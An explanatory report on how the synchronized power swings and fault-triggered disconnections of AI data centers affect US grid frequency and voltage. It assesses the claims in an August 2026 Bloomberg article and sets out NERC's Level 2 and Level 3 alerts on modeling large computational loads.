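# AI data center power swings and the stability of US power grids

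## How a power grid stays in balance and how AI data centers disturb it

An AI data center is a building or campus full of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft guide for grid engineers, reports that many data center sites now draw hundreds of megawatts (MW), and that developers propose single campuses of 1,000 to 2,000 MW or more. A large power plant produces about 1,000 MW. According to *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026), US data centers of all kinds used about 4.4 percent of the nation's electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as in 2018.

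Engineers use "load" to mean both equipment that draws power and the amount it draws. Data center load can disturb a grid in two ways. In a load swing, a data center's draw rises or falls fast while the site stays connected. In a disconnection, the site suddenly switches from the grid to its own backup power, usually after a minor fault nearby, and many sites may do so at the same moment. Both can happen on a grid with spare generating capacity, so they are separate from a capacity shortage, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) treats under the heading of resource adequacy.

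### The three grids and the organizations that run them

The contiguous United States has three main grids, called interconnections. The Eastern Interconnection covers roughly everything east of the Rocky Mountains except Texas, the Western Interconnection covers the land to the west, and the third covers most of Texas. Within an interconnection, all the conventional generators turn in sync. Only a few small direct-current links join the interconnections, and *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) explains that these links have essentially no effect on frequency. A frequency disturbance in Texas therefore doesn't spread to the other two interconnections.

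FERC, the federal agency that regulates interstate transmission, has also overseen grid reliability since 2005, but Congress did not authorize it to write the technical standards. According to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and they take effect in the US only once FERC approves them. FERC's *Reliability Explainer* traces NERC's origin to a November 1965 blackout that cut off power to more than 30 million people. NERC's rules were voluntary for decades, but it now enforces mandatory standards on utilities, power plant owners and grid operators. In August 2026, those standards still did not cover what NERC calls computational load, the demand of servers, storage and networking equipment.

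PJM, the largest US grid operator, directs power plants and high-voltage lines that serve 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. The utility Dominion Energy runs the lines in Northern Virginia, a part of PJM's territory where data centers are densely clustered. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the Texas grid and is solely responsible for balancing it, whereas many organizations divide that duty in the Eastern and Western grids.

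### Frequency

Grid electricity is alternating current, which flows back and forth 60 times a second. This rate, 60 hertz (Hz), is the grid's frequency, and it depends on how fast the generators spin. Steam, water or hot gas turns the generators, and the load on the grid resists that turning. When the two forces balance, the speed holds steady. If load exceeds generation, the generators slow down and frequency falls, while excess generation raises both. Grids store very little electricity, so operators have to keep generation and load matched from moment to moment.

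Inertia, the energy stored in the spinning machines, is the first thing to resist a change. Denholm and colleagues give an example in which thirty 1,000 MW generators serve 30,000 MW of load and one fails. The load still draws 30,000 MW, so each of the other 29 supplies about 34 MW more from the energy of its rotation. If each stores 4 gigawatt-seconds (enough to supply its full output for four seconds), frequency drops to about 59.7 Hz after one second and 59.5 Hz after about two. At 59.5 Hz in most of the country, or 59.3 Hz in Texas, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

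The same arithmetic applies when load disappears. If all thirty generators, which together store 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy, lose 1,000 MW of load, one gigawatt-second of surplus energy goes into the rotors every second. Stored energy grows with the square of speed, so frequency rises to 60 × √(121/120), or about 60.25 Hz, after one second and to about 60.5 Hz after two. Denholm and colleagues note that generators in the Western Interconnection begin to disconnect above roughly 60.5 Hz. The example leaves out every other control and describes a grid far smaller than the Eastern one. Doubling the size of the grid doubles the inertia and halves the speed of the change, so a given loss of load moves frequency more in Texas, the smallest of the three interconnections.

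Inertia slows a change in frequency for only seconds. In that time, governors detect the change in turbine speed and open or close the valves that feed the turbines. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares them to a car's cruise control. Governors stop the drift but do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. Automatic generation control, a central system backed by human dispatchers, does that by sending new instructions to power plants over roughly one to ten minutes.

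Engineers designed most of these balancing systems to handle the loss of a generator, which NERC says happens daily. The usual planning rule likewise requires operators to run the grid so that it survives the sudden loss of its most important generator or transmission facility. FERC's statement of the rule does not mention the sudden loss of a customer, but until recently few customers were large enough for that to matter.

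### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical counterpart of water pressure. Unlike frequency, it is local. The sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky lowers frequency from Miami to Toronto, but voltage can be too high in one county and normal in the next. Engineers often express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.9 per unit means 10 percent below normal.

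Reactive power holds voltage up. On an alternating-current line, voltage and current rise and fall at the same rate but do not peak at the same instant, so some of the power only moves back and forth between pieces of equipment and averages out to zero over each cycle. This reactive power does no useful work, but the grid cannot run without it. Equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that consumes it lowers the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to correct a surplus or deficit close to where it arises.

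When load disappears, voltage rises partly because of the transmission lines themselves. According to FERC's *Principles for Efficient and Reliable Reactive Power Supply and Consumption* (2005), a transmission line consumes reactive power when it is heavily loaded and supplies it when it is lightly loaded. When data centers drop a few hundred megawatts of load, the lines that fed them shift from consuming reactive power toward supplying it. Capacitor banks, which operators switch on to supply reactive power and support voltage under heavy load, push voltage higher still if they stay on after the load has gone. Operators correct this by switching off the capacitors and switching on reactors, which absorb the excess reactive power. Generators also adjust their reactive output automatically. If the voltage still climbs too far, it can exceed the insulation's limit and cause current to arc through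 the air.

### Faults and voltage dips

Lightning, a fallen branch or an animal on a power line can cause a short circuit, the most common kind of fault, in which a surge of current flows along an unintended path. Relays detect the surge and trigger circuit breakers, which disconnect the damaged section. This normally takes a few cycles. A cycle is one sixtieth of a second, so a three-cycle fault lasts a twentieth of a second.

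While the fault lasts, it lowers the voltage around it, most strongly nearby. Every customer in the area gets a brief dip, including those whose own lines are undamaged, and house lights may flicker. Voltage recovers once the breakers open. Relays often reconnect the line automatically after a short delay, in case the cause has gone. If it hasn't, the fault and the dip recur, so one broken line can expose backup equipment that counts dips to several in a row. These dips are normal on a working grid, so it matters whether a large customer can stay connected until they pass, an ability called ride-through.

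### From the substation to the chip

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report by engineers from grid operators, laboratories and manufacturers, describes how a conventional data center converts grid power in stages. A transformer at the site's substation lowers the grid's high voltage to about 11,000 to 15,000 volts. Backup generators connect at this voltage. Further transformers lower it to 400 to 600 volts, and the power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that keeps the servers running when grid power falters. Finally, a power supply unit in each server rack converts the power to 54 volts of direct current.

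The most common type of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) converts incoming alternating current to direct current and back again, with a battery permanently connected to the direct-current stage. With this design, a voltage dip can take a data center off the grid. The servers keep drawing the same power during the dip. Because power is voltage times current, the current must rise by 25% if voltage falls to 80% of its nominal level. If the current reaches the limit of the UPS's input stage, that stage shuts down and the battery takes over. The servers keep running, but the grid loses the site's load.

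Most computing and power equipment follows the ITIC curve, a chart from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, showing the voltages that computer equipment can withstand without damage or shutdown. The curve is a sensible guide for protecting computers, but it does not cover whether the grid can cope when a cluster of large sites disconnects at once. Meier and colleagues argue that large loads need a separate ride-through curve designed around the grid's needs. Owners and vendors also tend to keep equipment specifications confidential, which makes it hard for grid operators to predict the voltage at which a given site will disconnect.

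A voltage dip lasting a twentieth of a second can take a data center off the grid for half an hour. A site running on its UPS can return within seconds, but the batteries at the largest sites last only a minute or two. Once the backup generators take over, they usually run for at least 20 to 30 minutes.

Sites built only for AI training often leave out the UPS for their computing equipment because losing some work in a power failure costs less than batteries. They save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model, at intervals and resume from the last one. These sites can still drop off the grid suddenly, because without a UPS the rack power supplies disconnect when voltage leaves the ITIC curve. Cooling can also fail, because the electronic drives that run the pumps and fans have their own voltage limits. If cooling stops and no spare system takes over, the computers have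 to stop too.

### Why training load moves in step

On an ordinary grid, millions of refrigerators, lamps and motors switch on and off at unrelated times, so their combined demand is smooth. An AI training job splits one calculation across hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which must all finish their share of a step and combine their results before any can start the next, so their power use rises and falls together.

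Power rises and falls within each training step. It rises while the chips run a batch of data through the model to make predictions, and falls while they measure the errors. It rises again while they work backward through the model's layers to calculate how each internal value contributed to the errors, and falls while they adjust those values. The chips also idle together while they exchange results and, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), while the system saves a checkpoint.

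On an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, power falls by about 80 percent almost instantly when the chip switches from computing to communicating, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper that proposes a power supply to absorb such changes. On that basis, a job using 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. The change is softened before it reaches the grid because components in the rack power supplies stretch it over as much as 50 milliseconds, and because the data center also contains cooling and other equipment whose power use does not follow that of the chips. Meier and colleagues put the baseline of a training site at 60 to 70 percent of its peak, so its power swings much less than the chip figures suggest. How much of the swing reaches the grid depends largely on how the owner uses the site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI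 Cluster* (2026) describes large swings across the whole data center when a considerable majority of its GPUs work on one job.

A single machine failure can also halt an entire training job without warning. Meier and colleagues estimate that 30 to 50 percent of the active load may then disappear almost at once before the job restarts, and that this may happen tens of times a day.

Inference, or answering users' requests with a finished model, has no such common clock. Its power use jumps as requests arrive in bursts. Meier and colleagues describe drops of 80 to 90 percent in under a second, yet they rank inference sites as less variable than training sites and more variable than conventional data centers. Both can be true if separate requests partly average out across a site, which seems likely, though few operators publish their load profiles. Power use for ordinary cloud computing varies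 even less. ERCOT found that cloud computing sites in Texas roughly follow the daily pattern of demand on the whole grid, while storage sites hardly vary.

### Load swings and disconnections compared

Load swings start inside the data center and can happen without a fault on the grid. A single swing is seldom a problem. Repeated swings are more dangerous because a load that rises and falls at a regular rate makes power flows and frequency rise and fall at the same rate. Engineers call this a forced oscillation, and it can grow if its rate matches one at which the grid, or the shaft of a nearby generator, naturally vibrates. Large irregular swings do harm in a different way, by using up the reserves that operators keep for balancing.

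A disconnection starts with a voltage dip on the grid that reaches every data center in the area at once. Sites with similar protection settings then disconnect together. According to PJM, frequency rises above 60 Hz because generation now exceeds load, and voltage rises too. The frequency rise spreads across the whole interconnection and can push generators to their upper limits. The voltage rise is concentrated near the lost load, where it can force more equipment off the grid. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) treats oscillations and disconnections as separate risks and reports that grid operators have already observed both. Either can unfold within seconds, which leaves operators little time to act.

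Some companies now spread a single training job over several data centers. If a fault knocks one of them off the grid, the others pause and draw less power too, even though their own supply is undisturbed. Meier and colleagues warn that demand at several sites of more than 1,000 MW each could drop at once in this way, and they say the possible size of such an event keeps changing.

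## What Bloomberg reported in August 2026

On August 6, 2026, Bloomberg published *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, by Naureen Malik. Malik writes that load swings at AI data centers are breaking or wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems unusually early, and that the same swings could destabilize power grids. Malik interviewed more than three dozen people in the US and Europe, including equipment suppliers, data center developers, utilities, grid operators, insurers and regulators. Almost all of them said that the physical stress on the facilities was evident. Malik doesn't say how many of them saw a danger to the grid, and none of the people named in the article works for a utility or a grid operator.

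### Damage inside the data centers

Several interviewees said cranks had broken off small natural gas engines that generate power at data centers. One said gas turbines had cracked at Colossus, the AI company xAI's computing site in Memphis, Tennessee, and that batteries there now smooth the swings to protect the turbines. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to Bloomberg. Andrew Cunningham, chief executive of GeoPura, described cracked turbines at much smaller data centers in the UK. GeoPura supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power flows. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, and others in the industry told Malik that some smoothing batteries had to be replaced within months or even weeks. A person involved in financing data centers said some run closer to 80 percent of the time than the 100 percent their investors assume. At 80 percent, a data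 center would be offline about 73 days a year.

People in different businesses gave consistent accounts, so the swings are probably real and severe. Their accounts are weaker evidence about the effect on the grid, because the engines and turbines that broke were generating power for data centers. When a site runs on its own generators, a few machines absorb the whole swing, whereas hundreds of machines share it on the grid.

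The inertia arithmetic from the previous section gives an idea of the difference. Suppose an isolated site has 1,500 MW of generators that store 4 gigawatt-seconds of energy per 1,000 MW, and its draw suddenly falls by 500 MW. If nothing else responded, its frequency would reach about 62.4 Hz after one second. The same drop would raise frequency to only about 60.1 Hz on the 30,000 MW grid that Denholm and colleagues used as their example. A swing that cracks a turbine at an isolated site may therefore barely change a large grid's frequency.

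The report's main example of a delayed project also involves a site that will start off the grid. Joulent and the oil company Chevron are developing a 2,670 MW AI campus in West Texas. Joulent's chief executive, Chris James, told Malik that power delivery would begin in 2028 instead of 2027 because the schedule included extra engineering time to meet Microsoft's requirement of 99.999 percent reliability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. But Lee (2026), in *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas*, had reported in June that the gas plant would not initially connect to the grid. Chevron's announcement, which Power Online carried as *Chevron Signs 20-Year Power Agreement With Microsoft For West Texas Data Center* (2026), likewise describes a plant that supplies dedicated electricity to one data center. The delay is therefore evidence that load swings can delay a developer's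 project, but it doesn't show whether they harm the grid.

That example also changed after publication. The version that Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, ran on August 13 omits Microsoft's reliability requirement without explanation. It adds a statement from James that developers cannot build data centers and their power supply independently. The grid claims are the same in both versions. Separately, a state permit freeze could now delay the project's final investment decision to 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor relayed in *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026).

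### The Boston comparison

Mainspring Energy sells on-site generators and works on microgrids, which are small power systems that can run separately from the main grid. Its founder and president, Shannon Miller, told Malik that a one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) data center is equivalent to a city the size of Boston, and that half of it can flicker on and off every few seconds.

A rough calculation can test the first part, about size. The city's emissions page, *Boston's Carbon Emissions*, gives a population of more than 711,000 in 2024 but no total for electricity use. *New England's Electricity Use*, from the regional grid operator ISO New England, gives the region's population as 15.1 million and its 2024 consumption as 116,719 gigawatt-hours. Boston has about 4.7 percent of the region's people, and the table below assigns it the same share of the electricity. The 2025 figure is a forecast published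 in the Franklin Observer's *Regional Demand for Electricity Expected to Rise Sharply*.

| Measure | New England | Boston, by share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Average draw, 2024 | about 13,300 MW | about 630 MW |
| Forecast summer peak, 2025 | 24,803 MW | about 1,170 MW |
| Record summer peak | 28,130 MW | about 1,320 MW |

Miller's comparison is fair as a statement of scale. A data center drawing 1,000 MW would use about 1.6 times as much power as Boston does on average, and roughly 75 to 85 percent as much as Boston does at its peak.

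The estimate could be too high or too low, since Boston has many offices, hospitals and universities but also many small apartments. It can be roughly checked against City of Boston emissions data, in which electricity accounts for 41 percent of the 3.9 million metric tons from buildings. Dividing those electricity emissions by the estimated consumption gives about 0.29 tons per megawatt-hour, which is plausible for a region that burns a lot of natural gas but also uses nuclear power and hydropower.

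Malik adds that some planned campuses are more than five times as large and would use nearly as much power on average as New York City. New York has about twelve times Boston's population, so if both comparisons referred to average use, Boston would have to use more than twice as much electricity per person as New York. The Boston comparison makes more sense if it refers to the city's peak use.

The second part of Miller's claim, about flickering, is harder to support. At a 1,000 MW site, it would mean swings of 500 MW, but Miller cites no recording of such a swing and no site where one occurred. Meier and colleagues give a baseline of 60 to 70 percent of peak, which would limit the regular swing at a 1,000 MW training site to 300 or 400 MW. They also describe sudden drops of up to half the active load, but these happen only when a machine failure halts a training job. Miller seems to have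 combined the size of these rarer drops with the timing of the regular swings.

Even so, the comparison to half a city switching on and off is roughly right. Half of Boston's average draw is about 315 MW, which is within the range that Meier and colleagues' baseline implies.

### The 1.5-gigawatt spike

Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive, founded Heron Power Electronics, which is developing equipment to manage power fluctuations for the servers that Nvidia plans to release in 2027. Baglino told Malik that AI power use sometimes spikes as much as 50 percent above design capacity, so a one-gigawatt facility may use 1.5 gigawatts "for a split second".

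Baglino does not say where in the facility this spike occurs, though the location makes a large difference to the grid. A chip can briefly exceed its rated power, but a whole site could exceed its own by half only if nearly all its chips spiked at the same instant. The chips would also have to spike by more than half, because the cooling equipment would not spike with them. If computing took 800 MW of the site's 1,000 MW, for example, the chips would have to jump to 1,300 MW, 63 percent above their normal maximum.

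The spike would also have to pass through the site's power equipment before it reached the substation. The rack power supplies can stretch a change over 50 milliseconds, so they would considerably flatten a spike of a few milliseconds. A spike of a few tenths of a second would get through more easily, but "a split second" could mean either length.

The claim is therefore more convincing as a description of how chips and racks affect the equipment that supplies their power, which is the equipment Heron wants to sell. Only a recording from the point where a large site connects to the grid would establish that the 1,500 MW figure holds there, and Baglino offers none.

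### The blackout warning

Sreemant Roy, a power-quality expert and global offer manager at Schneider Electric, made the most serious claim. He told Malik that the fluctuating draw of AI data centers causes grid instability and, "if not corrected", could lead to blackouts or power outages. Schneider makes electrical equipment for data centers, including uninterruptible power supplies.

Roy was especially concerned about sub-synchronous oscillations, in which power flow rises and falls more slowly than the grid's 60 cycles a second. These can damage equipment elsewhere on the network, and Roy said they had made utilities around the world "very worried".

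The mechanism is sound in principle, since repeated training steps can drive a forced oscillation. But Roy does not say how large the swing would have to be, how closely the rates would have to match, or how long the oscillation would have to last before equipment failed or customers lost power, and a reader would need those details to judge the risk. Roy also does not point to a blackout that began this way. In the warning Malik quotes, Roy describes what could happen if nobody corrects the problem, but does not estimate how likely that is.

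Malik also compares data centers with wind and solar power, whose output often changes greatly from hour to hour, and writes that AI can put this volatility "on steroids". The comparison conflates two problems. Dispatchers and automatic generation control can follow changes that take minutes or hours, but not a load that rises and falls every few seconds. A grid could therefore handle wind and solar power well and still have trouble with AI training, or the reverse.

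The grid section of the report is about load swings. Malik does not describe disconnections, and Roy's warning is not about them, although a 3,800 MW disconnection had occurred in Virginia the month before.

### Measurements, named sites and expert judgment

Only one of the grid claims rests on a systematic count. NERC evaluated more than 33,000 MW of operating data centers and found that about three quarters of the computer models representing them were inadequate. This finding, discussed in the next section, concerns how well engineers can predict the behavior of data centers and does not measure how much the sites disturb the grid.

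Bloomberg identifies two sites, Colossus and a campus in West Texas, both in the half of its report about equipment. The account of Colossus relies on one anonymous person, and the West Texas campus does not yet exist. The report includes no grid recordings and no case of a load swing damaging another customer's equipment or causing an outage. Miller, Baglino and Roy's statements about the grid are expert judgment.

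All three, like some of the people who described the damage, work for companies that stand to gain if data center owners worry about power swings. Jon Parrella, who compared the swings to shifting a Ferrari from sixth gear straight to first, runs Terraflow Energy, a developer of energy storage. These interests are a reason to ask for measurements but not to dismiss the claims, because companies that repair or replace such equipment are likely to hear about failures early. Data center owners also have reasons to keep quiet about failures. An idle site can lose thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars in revenue a minute, according to estimates Malik gathered, and lenders are already nervous about the industry's spending.

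### Nvidia's response and the report's reception

Nvidia seems to have the opposite interest, since it sells the chips whose power use causes the swings, but it did not dispute them in the response Malik reports. Dion Harris, Nvidia's senior director of hyperscale infrastructure solutions, said that the company began to work more closely with power experts while developing its Blackwell chips, which it first released in 2024. He added that Nvidia runs these chips in its own data centers and is trying to make deployments smoother in both building design and power delivery. In the remarks Bloomberg published, Harris gave no figures for the size of the swings or for any improvement since 2024, and did not address the risk to the grid. Malik writes that the whole industry is aware of the problem and working on it, with responses that include dummy computation, batteries and a federal test site.

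Some opponents of restrictions on data centers had already accepted part of the argument. In April 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*. It agrees with critics that sharper power spikes are a real physical stress, but argues for technical and operational fixes instead of bans or caps.

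The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that logs harm involving AI. On the day of the Bloomberg report, it added the entry *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), which lists the equipment damage as harm that has already occurred and grid instability as a potential risk. This distinction matches the evidence in the Bloomberg report. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which adds no evidence of its own and does not represent the OECD's official view.

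## The warnings NERC issued in September 2025 and May 2026

Malik's article cites two NERC documents: "a September report" with the finding about load models, and an alert from earlier in 2026. The finding almost certainly comes from a report that NERC published in March 2026, not in September. NERC sent the alert to grid companies, not to data centers as the article says.

### NERC's three alert levels

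NERC keeps a register of the organizations that must follow its standards, and it uses alerts to warn them of problems that the standards may not yet cover. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026), a presentation by NERC's chief engineer, describes three levels of alert. A Level 1 alert gives information and needs no reply. A Level 2 alert recommends specific actions. A Level 3 alert lists actions that NERC considers essential to the reliability of the grid, and NERC's board must approve it first. Organizations that receive a Level 2 or Level 3 alert must reply, but they do not have to take the actions.

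### The source of the 33-gigawatt finding

NERC's *Industry Recommendation* (2025), a Level 2 alert about data centers dated September 9, consists mostly of questions. It mentions several events, most of them in 2024 or 2025, in which demand from large loads unexpectedly fell by more than 1,000 MW. Its five recommendations cover the technical conditions for connecting large loads, studies of their effect on the grid, tests before they open, communication with their operators, and demand forecasts. In one of the 105 questions that follow, NERC asks grid planners whether they have any large loads whose behavior in a disturbance is unknown.

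The alert contains neither the 33,000 MW figure nor the three-quarters figure. Replies were not due until January 28, 2026, and NERC said it would publish the results later. A timeline in *Expert Panel on Large Load Tools and Efforts* (McCurry, 2026) dates the report of those results to March 2026. The report's title, *Aggregated Report on NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, repeats the name of the September alert, which may explain why the two were confused.

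In the alert, NERC asked transmission owners and local distribution companies to list every large load they served or expected to connect by the end of 2027, and to attach the computer model of each. Companies with no size threshold of their own were to list sites of 20 MW or more. The 33,000 MW is therefore probably the total for the operating data centers on those lists, and three quarters is probably the share of their models that NERC judged inadequate. The sample is large, equal to the output of about 33 large power plants, but it covers only sites that grid companies knew about and reported.

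Malik describes the finding as a share of models. The share of megawatts that is poorly represented could be higher or lower than three quarters, depending on how good the largest sites' models are.

The replies also help explain why so many models were poor. Felter summarizes the March report in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations*, written for the Midwest Reliability Organization, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC. Most grid companies had no direct contact with the owners of large loads, which made it hard to get data for a model. They also had few recordings of how these loads behaved during disturbances, so they could not check the models they had. According to Lauby, many were waiting for another organization, usually their regional grid operator, to act.

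### What a load model does

A load model is a set of equations that gives the power a customer will draw as voltage and frequency change. To test a grid, planners start a simulation from a normal state, such as a hot afternoon with high demand, and apply a short circuit at a chosen point. In steps of a few milliseconds, the program uses the load models to calculate how much power customers draw, along with the voltage across the network and the speed of the generators. After a few AC cycles, simulated circuit breakers disconnect the damaged line, and the planners check whether voltage and frequency recover.

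For decades, rough load models were good enough. ESIG's *Large Loads Modeling for Dynamic Studies* (2026), a guide from the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, explains that individual loads were small and widely scattered compared with generators. Planners first used what engineers call a ZIP model, which treats the load as a mixture of three types. If P₀ is the normal draw and V is the voltage per unit, the draw is:

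P = P₀ × (aV² + bV + c), where a + b + c = 1

Share a behaves like an electric heater, whose power falls with the square of the voltage. Share b draws a constant current, so its power falls in proportion to the voltage. Share c draws the same power at any voltage, as servers do during a brief dip.

The draw returns to P₀ as soon as the voltage returns to normal, whatever values the planner chooses for a, b and c, so the equation cannot represent a data center that has switched to its own backup power.

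Planners later adopted a more detailed "composite" model, but Dharmawardena (2025), a NERC engineer, said that it could not represent all the relevant characteristics of a data center. He dded that some planners were using a model of electric vehicles instead. In June 2026, ERCOT (2026) reported that there was still no standard model for large computational loads. It advised planners to model each component of a site separately, and it accepted custom models if they represented the site properly.

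### A worked example

Suppose four data centers in one area of the 30,000 MW grid from Denholm and colleagues' example each draw 300 MW. A short circuit lasting three cycles (0.05 seconds) then lowers the voltage at all four to 0.70 per unit. Each site's UPS switches to its battery if the voltage stays below 0.85 per unit for more than 0.02 seconds. The table shows what a simulation would predict with four load models, only the last of which includes the UPS setting.

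| Load model | Combined draw during the fault | Combined draw one second later |
|---|---|---|
| Constant power | 1,200 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Constant current | 840 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Constant impedance (like a heater) | 588 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Switches to battery after 0.02 seconds | 1,200 MW, then 0 | 0 |

The fault looks harmless with any of the first three models. The largest reduction, 612 MW for a twentieth of a second, would raise the grid's frequency by less than 0.01 Hz. The grid has 1,200 MW too much generation in the last case. If nothing else responded, frequency would reach about 60.3 Hz after one second and 60.6 Hz after two, above the level at which generators in the Western Interconnection begin to disconnect. Voltage near the data centers would also rise.

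A planner who relied on one of the first three models might approve a fifth data center in the same area, and the grid's operators would have no plan for losing 1,200 MW at once. Conversely, if a model shows data centers disconnecting when they would stay on the grid, the utility may delay a connection or pay for equipment it doesn't need.

The result depends on the delay as much as on the voltage threshold. In its May 2026 alert, NERC gives the example of a relay that disconnects a site after 30 seconds at 0.85 per unit. With that delay, all four data centers would stay connected, because the dip would end long before 30 seconds had passed. A planner who knows the threshold but not the delay cannot tell whether this fault would remove 1,200 MW or nothing. Planners also need to know when a site will return, because a model that brings the load back after one second would hide a disconnection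 that lasts half an hour.

Such errors have occurred in practice. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) says that NERC has analyzed numerous disconnections of computational load in the Eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and that planning studies did not predict them. This is stronger evidence than the three-quarters figure because it compares the studies with real events. Chaspiere, who writes a newsletter on grid stability, argues that every fault study of a grid with many data centers has used a model that misrepresents the data centers. NERC's finding does not support a claim that broad, since about a quarter of the models were not judged inadequate.

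### The Level 3 alert of May 4, 2026

By July 2025, NERC was already advising grid companies to require large loads to provide dynamic models, which show how a site responds to a disturbance. *Continued Large Load Discussion* (2025), a presentation from the New York State Reliability Council, lists this advice among the lessons of the 1,500 MW disconnection in Virginia. NERC repeated the advice in its Level 2 alert two months later. After reading the replies to that alert, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, a level it had used only twice before. Utility Dive reports that the previous Level 3 alert, a year earlier, concerned solar, wind and battery plants, which had also disconnected during grid disturbances.

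NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) gives the replies to the first alert as its main reason. NERC had found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, although they had long experience with traditional loads. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, adds that NERC had observed sudden load reductions and significant oscillations that left operators little or no time to respond. The 2026 alert contains no new measurements and refers readers to the March report and an earlier incident review. Because NERC based the second alert largely on replies to the first, the two are not independent evidence of the danger.

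The alert sets out seven "Essential Actions":

| Action | Who should act | What NERC wants them to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planners and transmission owners | List the model data that data centers must supply and make it a condition of connection |
| 2 | Planners | Study how much computational load an area can take and how much one fault could remove |
| 3 | Planning coordinators | Review their studies when a data center grows, changes its settings or changes its use |
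| 4 | Transmission owners | Test new data centers and compare the finished site with its model |
| 5 | Planners and transmission owners | Correct weaknesses in the grid that would cut off data centers after ordinary faults, and work with owners on ride-through |
| 6 | Transmission owners | Install recorders that capture how data centers behave during disturbances |
| 7 | Grid operators | Set up direct communication with data centers and give them instructions that prevent emergencies |

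Action 1 addresses the flaw in the worked example. NERC recommends the PERC1 model ("Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing"), or one at least as capable. PERC1 can represent equipment that stops drawing power and later reconnects. NERC also wants planners to model computers separately from cooling equipment, and to collect each site's UPS settings and the voltage and timing at which it would reconnect.

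The tests in Action 4 would catch only some errors. NERC suggests raising and lowering the voltage by 10 percent, where possible, while the computers are running. In the worked example, lowering the voltage by 10 percent would leave it at 0.90 per unit, above the 0.85 threshold, so all four data centers would pass the test but disconnect during the fault. Recordings of real faults are a better check on such settings, so Action 6 is especially important.

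Under Action 5, planners and transmission owners are supposed to prevent faults from cutting off computational load, but NERC excludes reductions that the customer initiates, such as when a data center switches itself to backup power. For those cases, NERC asks transmission owners only to work with customers on ride-through "where possible", within the limits of the customers' equipment. Under Action 2, planners should still count such disconnections when they estimate how much load a fault could remove. The summary in Lauby's presentation, "No load decrease for typically cleared faults", sounds stronger than the action itself.

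In the draft of Action 2 that NERC's board received in April, planners were to study the stability of areas with computational loads at least once a year, but the final version sets no interval for these studies.

Much less of the alert deals with load swings, the subject of the grid section in Malik's article. In Action 1, NERC asks for each site's fastest expected change in megawatts per minute, which is a poor measure of a load that rises and falls every few seconds. A site could swing by 300 MW several times within a minute and end at the level where it started. NERC addressed swings more directly in the Level 2 alert, recommending that transmission owners set design requirements to limit oscillations at several kinds of natural frequency, including those of individual generators. Jacobs (2026), in *What are Data Centers Doing to the Electric Grid?*, notes that NERC did not consult power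 plant owners for either alert, although rapid swings can damage their equipment.

### Who had to reply, and who had to act

NERC addressed the Level 3 alert to six kinds of organization that plan, own or operate the transmission grid or keep it in balance. Data center owners were not on NERC's register, so it had no authority to make them reply. Malik is therefore wrong to say that the alert required big data centers to address the risks and respond by August 3.

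The grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer its questions by August 3, but they did not have to carry out its seven actions. NERC writes that the alert "does not create a mandatory obligation to take the Essential Actions" and that companies will face no penalty for not taking them. A company could still be penalized if the same failure broke an existing standard. Energy-Storage.news' *NERC's level 3 alert puts data centres on notice* nevertheless describes "seven mandatory actions". *Large Loads Action Plan* (Dharmawardena, 2026) says that companies are "urged" to take the actions, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), correctly distinguishes the alert from a new standard.

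The alert can still affect data centers indirectly. If a transmission owner makes model data a condition of connection, a developer has to supply it to get power. This gives the transmission owner considerable leverage over new sites but probably less over those already running. Some developers may have little data to supply, though. Hooman Ghaffarzadeh, an engineer at the battery supplier Wärtsilä, told Energy-Storage.news that developers commonly had no forecast of how their sites' power use would vary.

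Jacobs, an analyst at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, doubts that voluntary action will be enough. Utilities can raise their profits by connecting data centers, which gives them a reason not to be strict. Jacobs also points to earlier blackouts in which cold weather disabled gas-burning power plants. NERC described that problem repeatedly, but for a long time its reports led only to voluntary recommendations. NERC intended the alert as an interim measure while it wrote mandatory rules. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November.

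### The 33 questions and their answers

In the first seven questions, companies rate how much work each of the seven actions would take, from "low effort" to "cumbersome". In the eighth, they say whether they would need help from another business or a regulator, and the ninth is for comments. The other 24 are for particular kinds of company, which report whether they already take the relevant action and, if not, whether they plan to adopt it in 2026, 2027, 2028 or later. A company with no such plans has to explain why.

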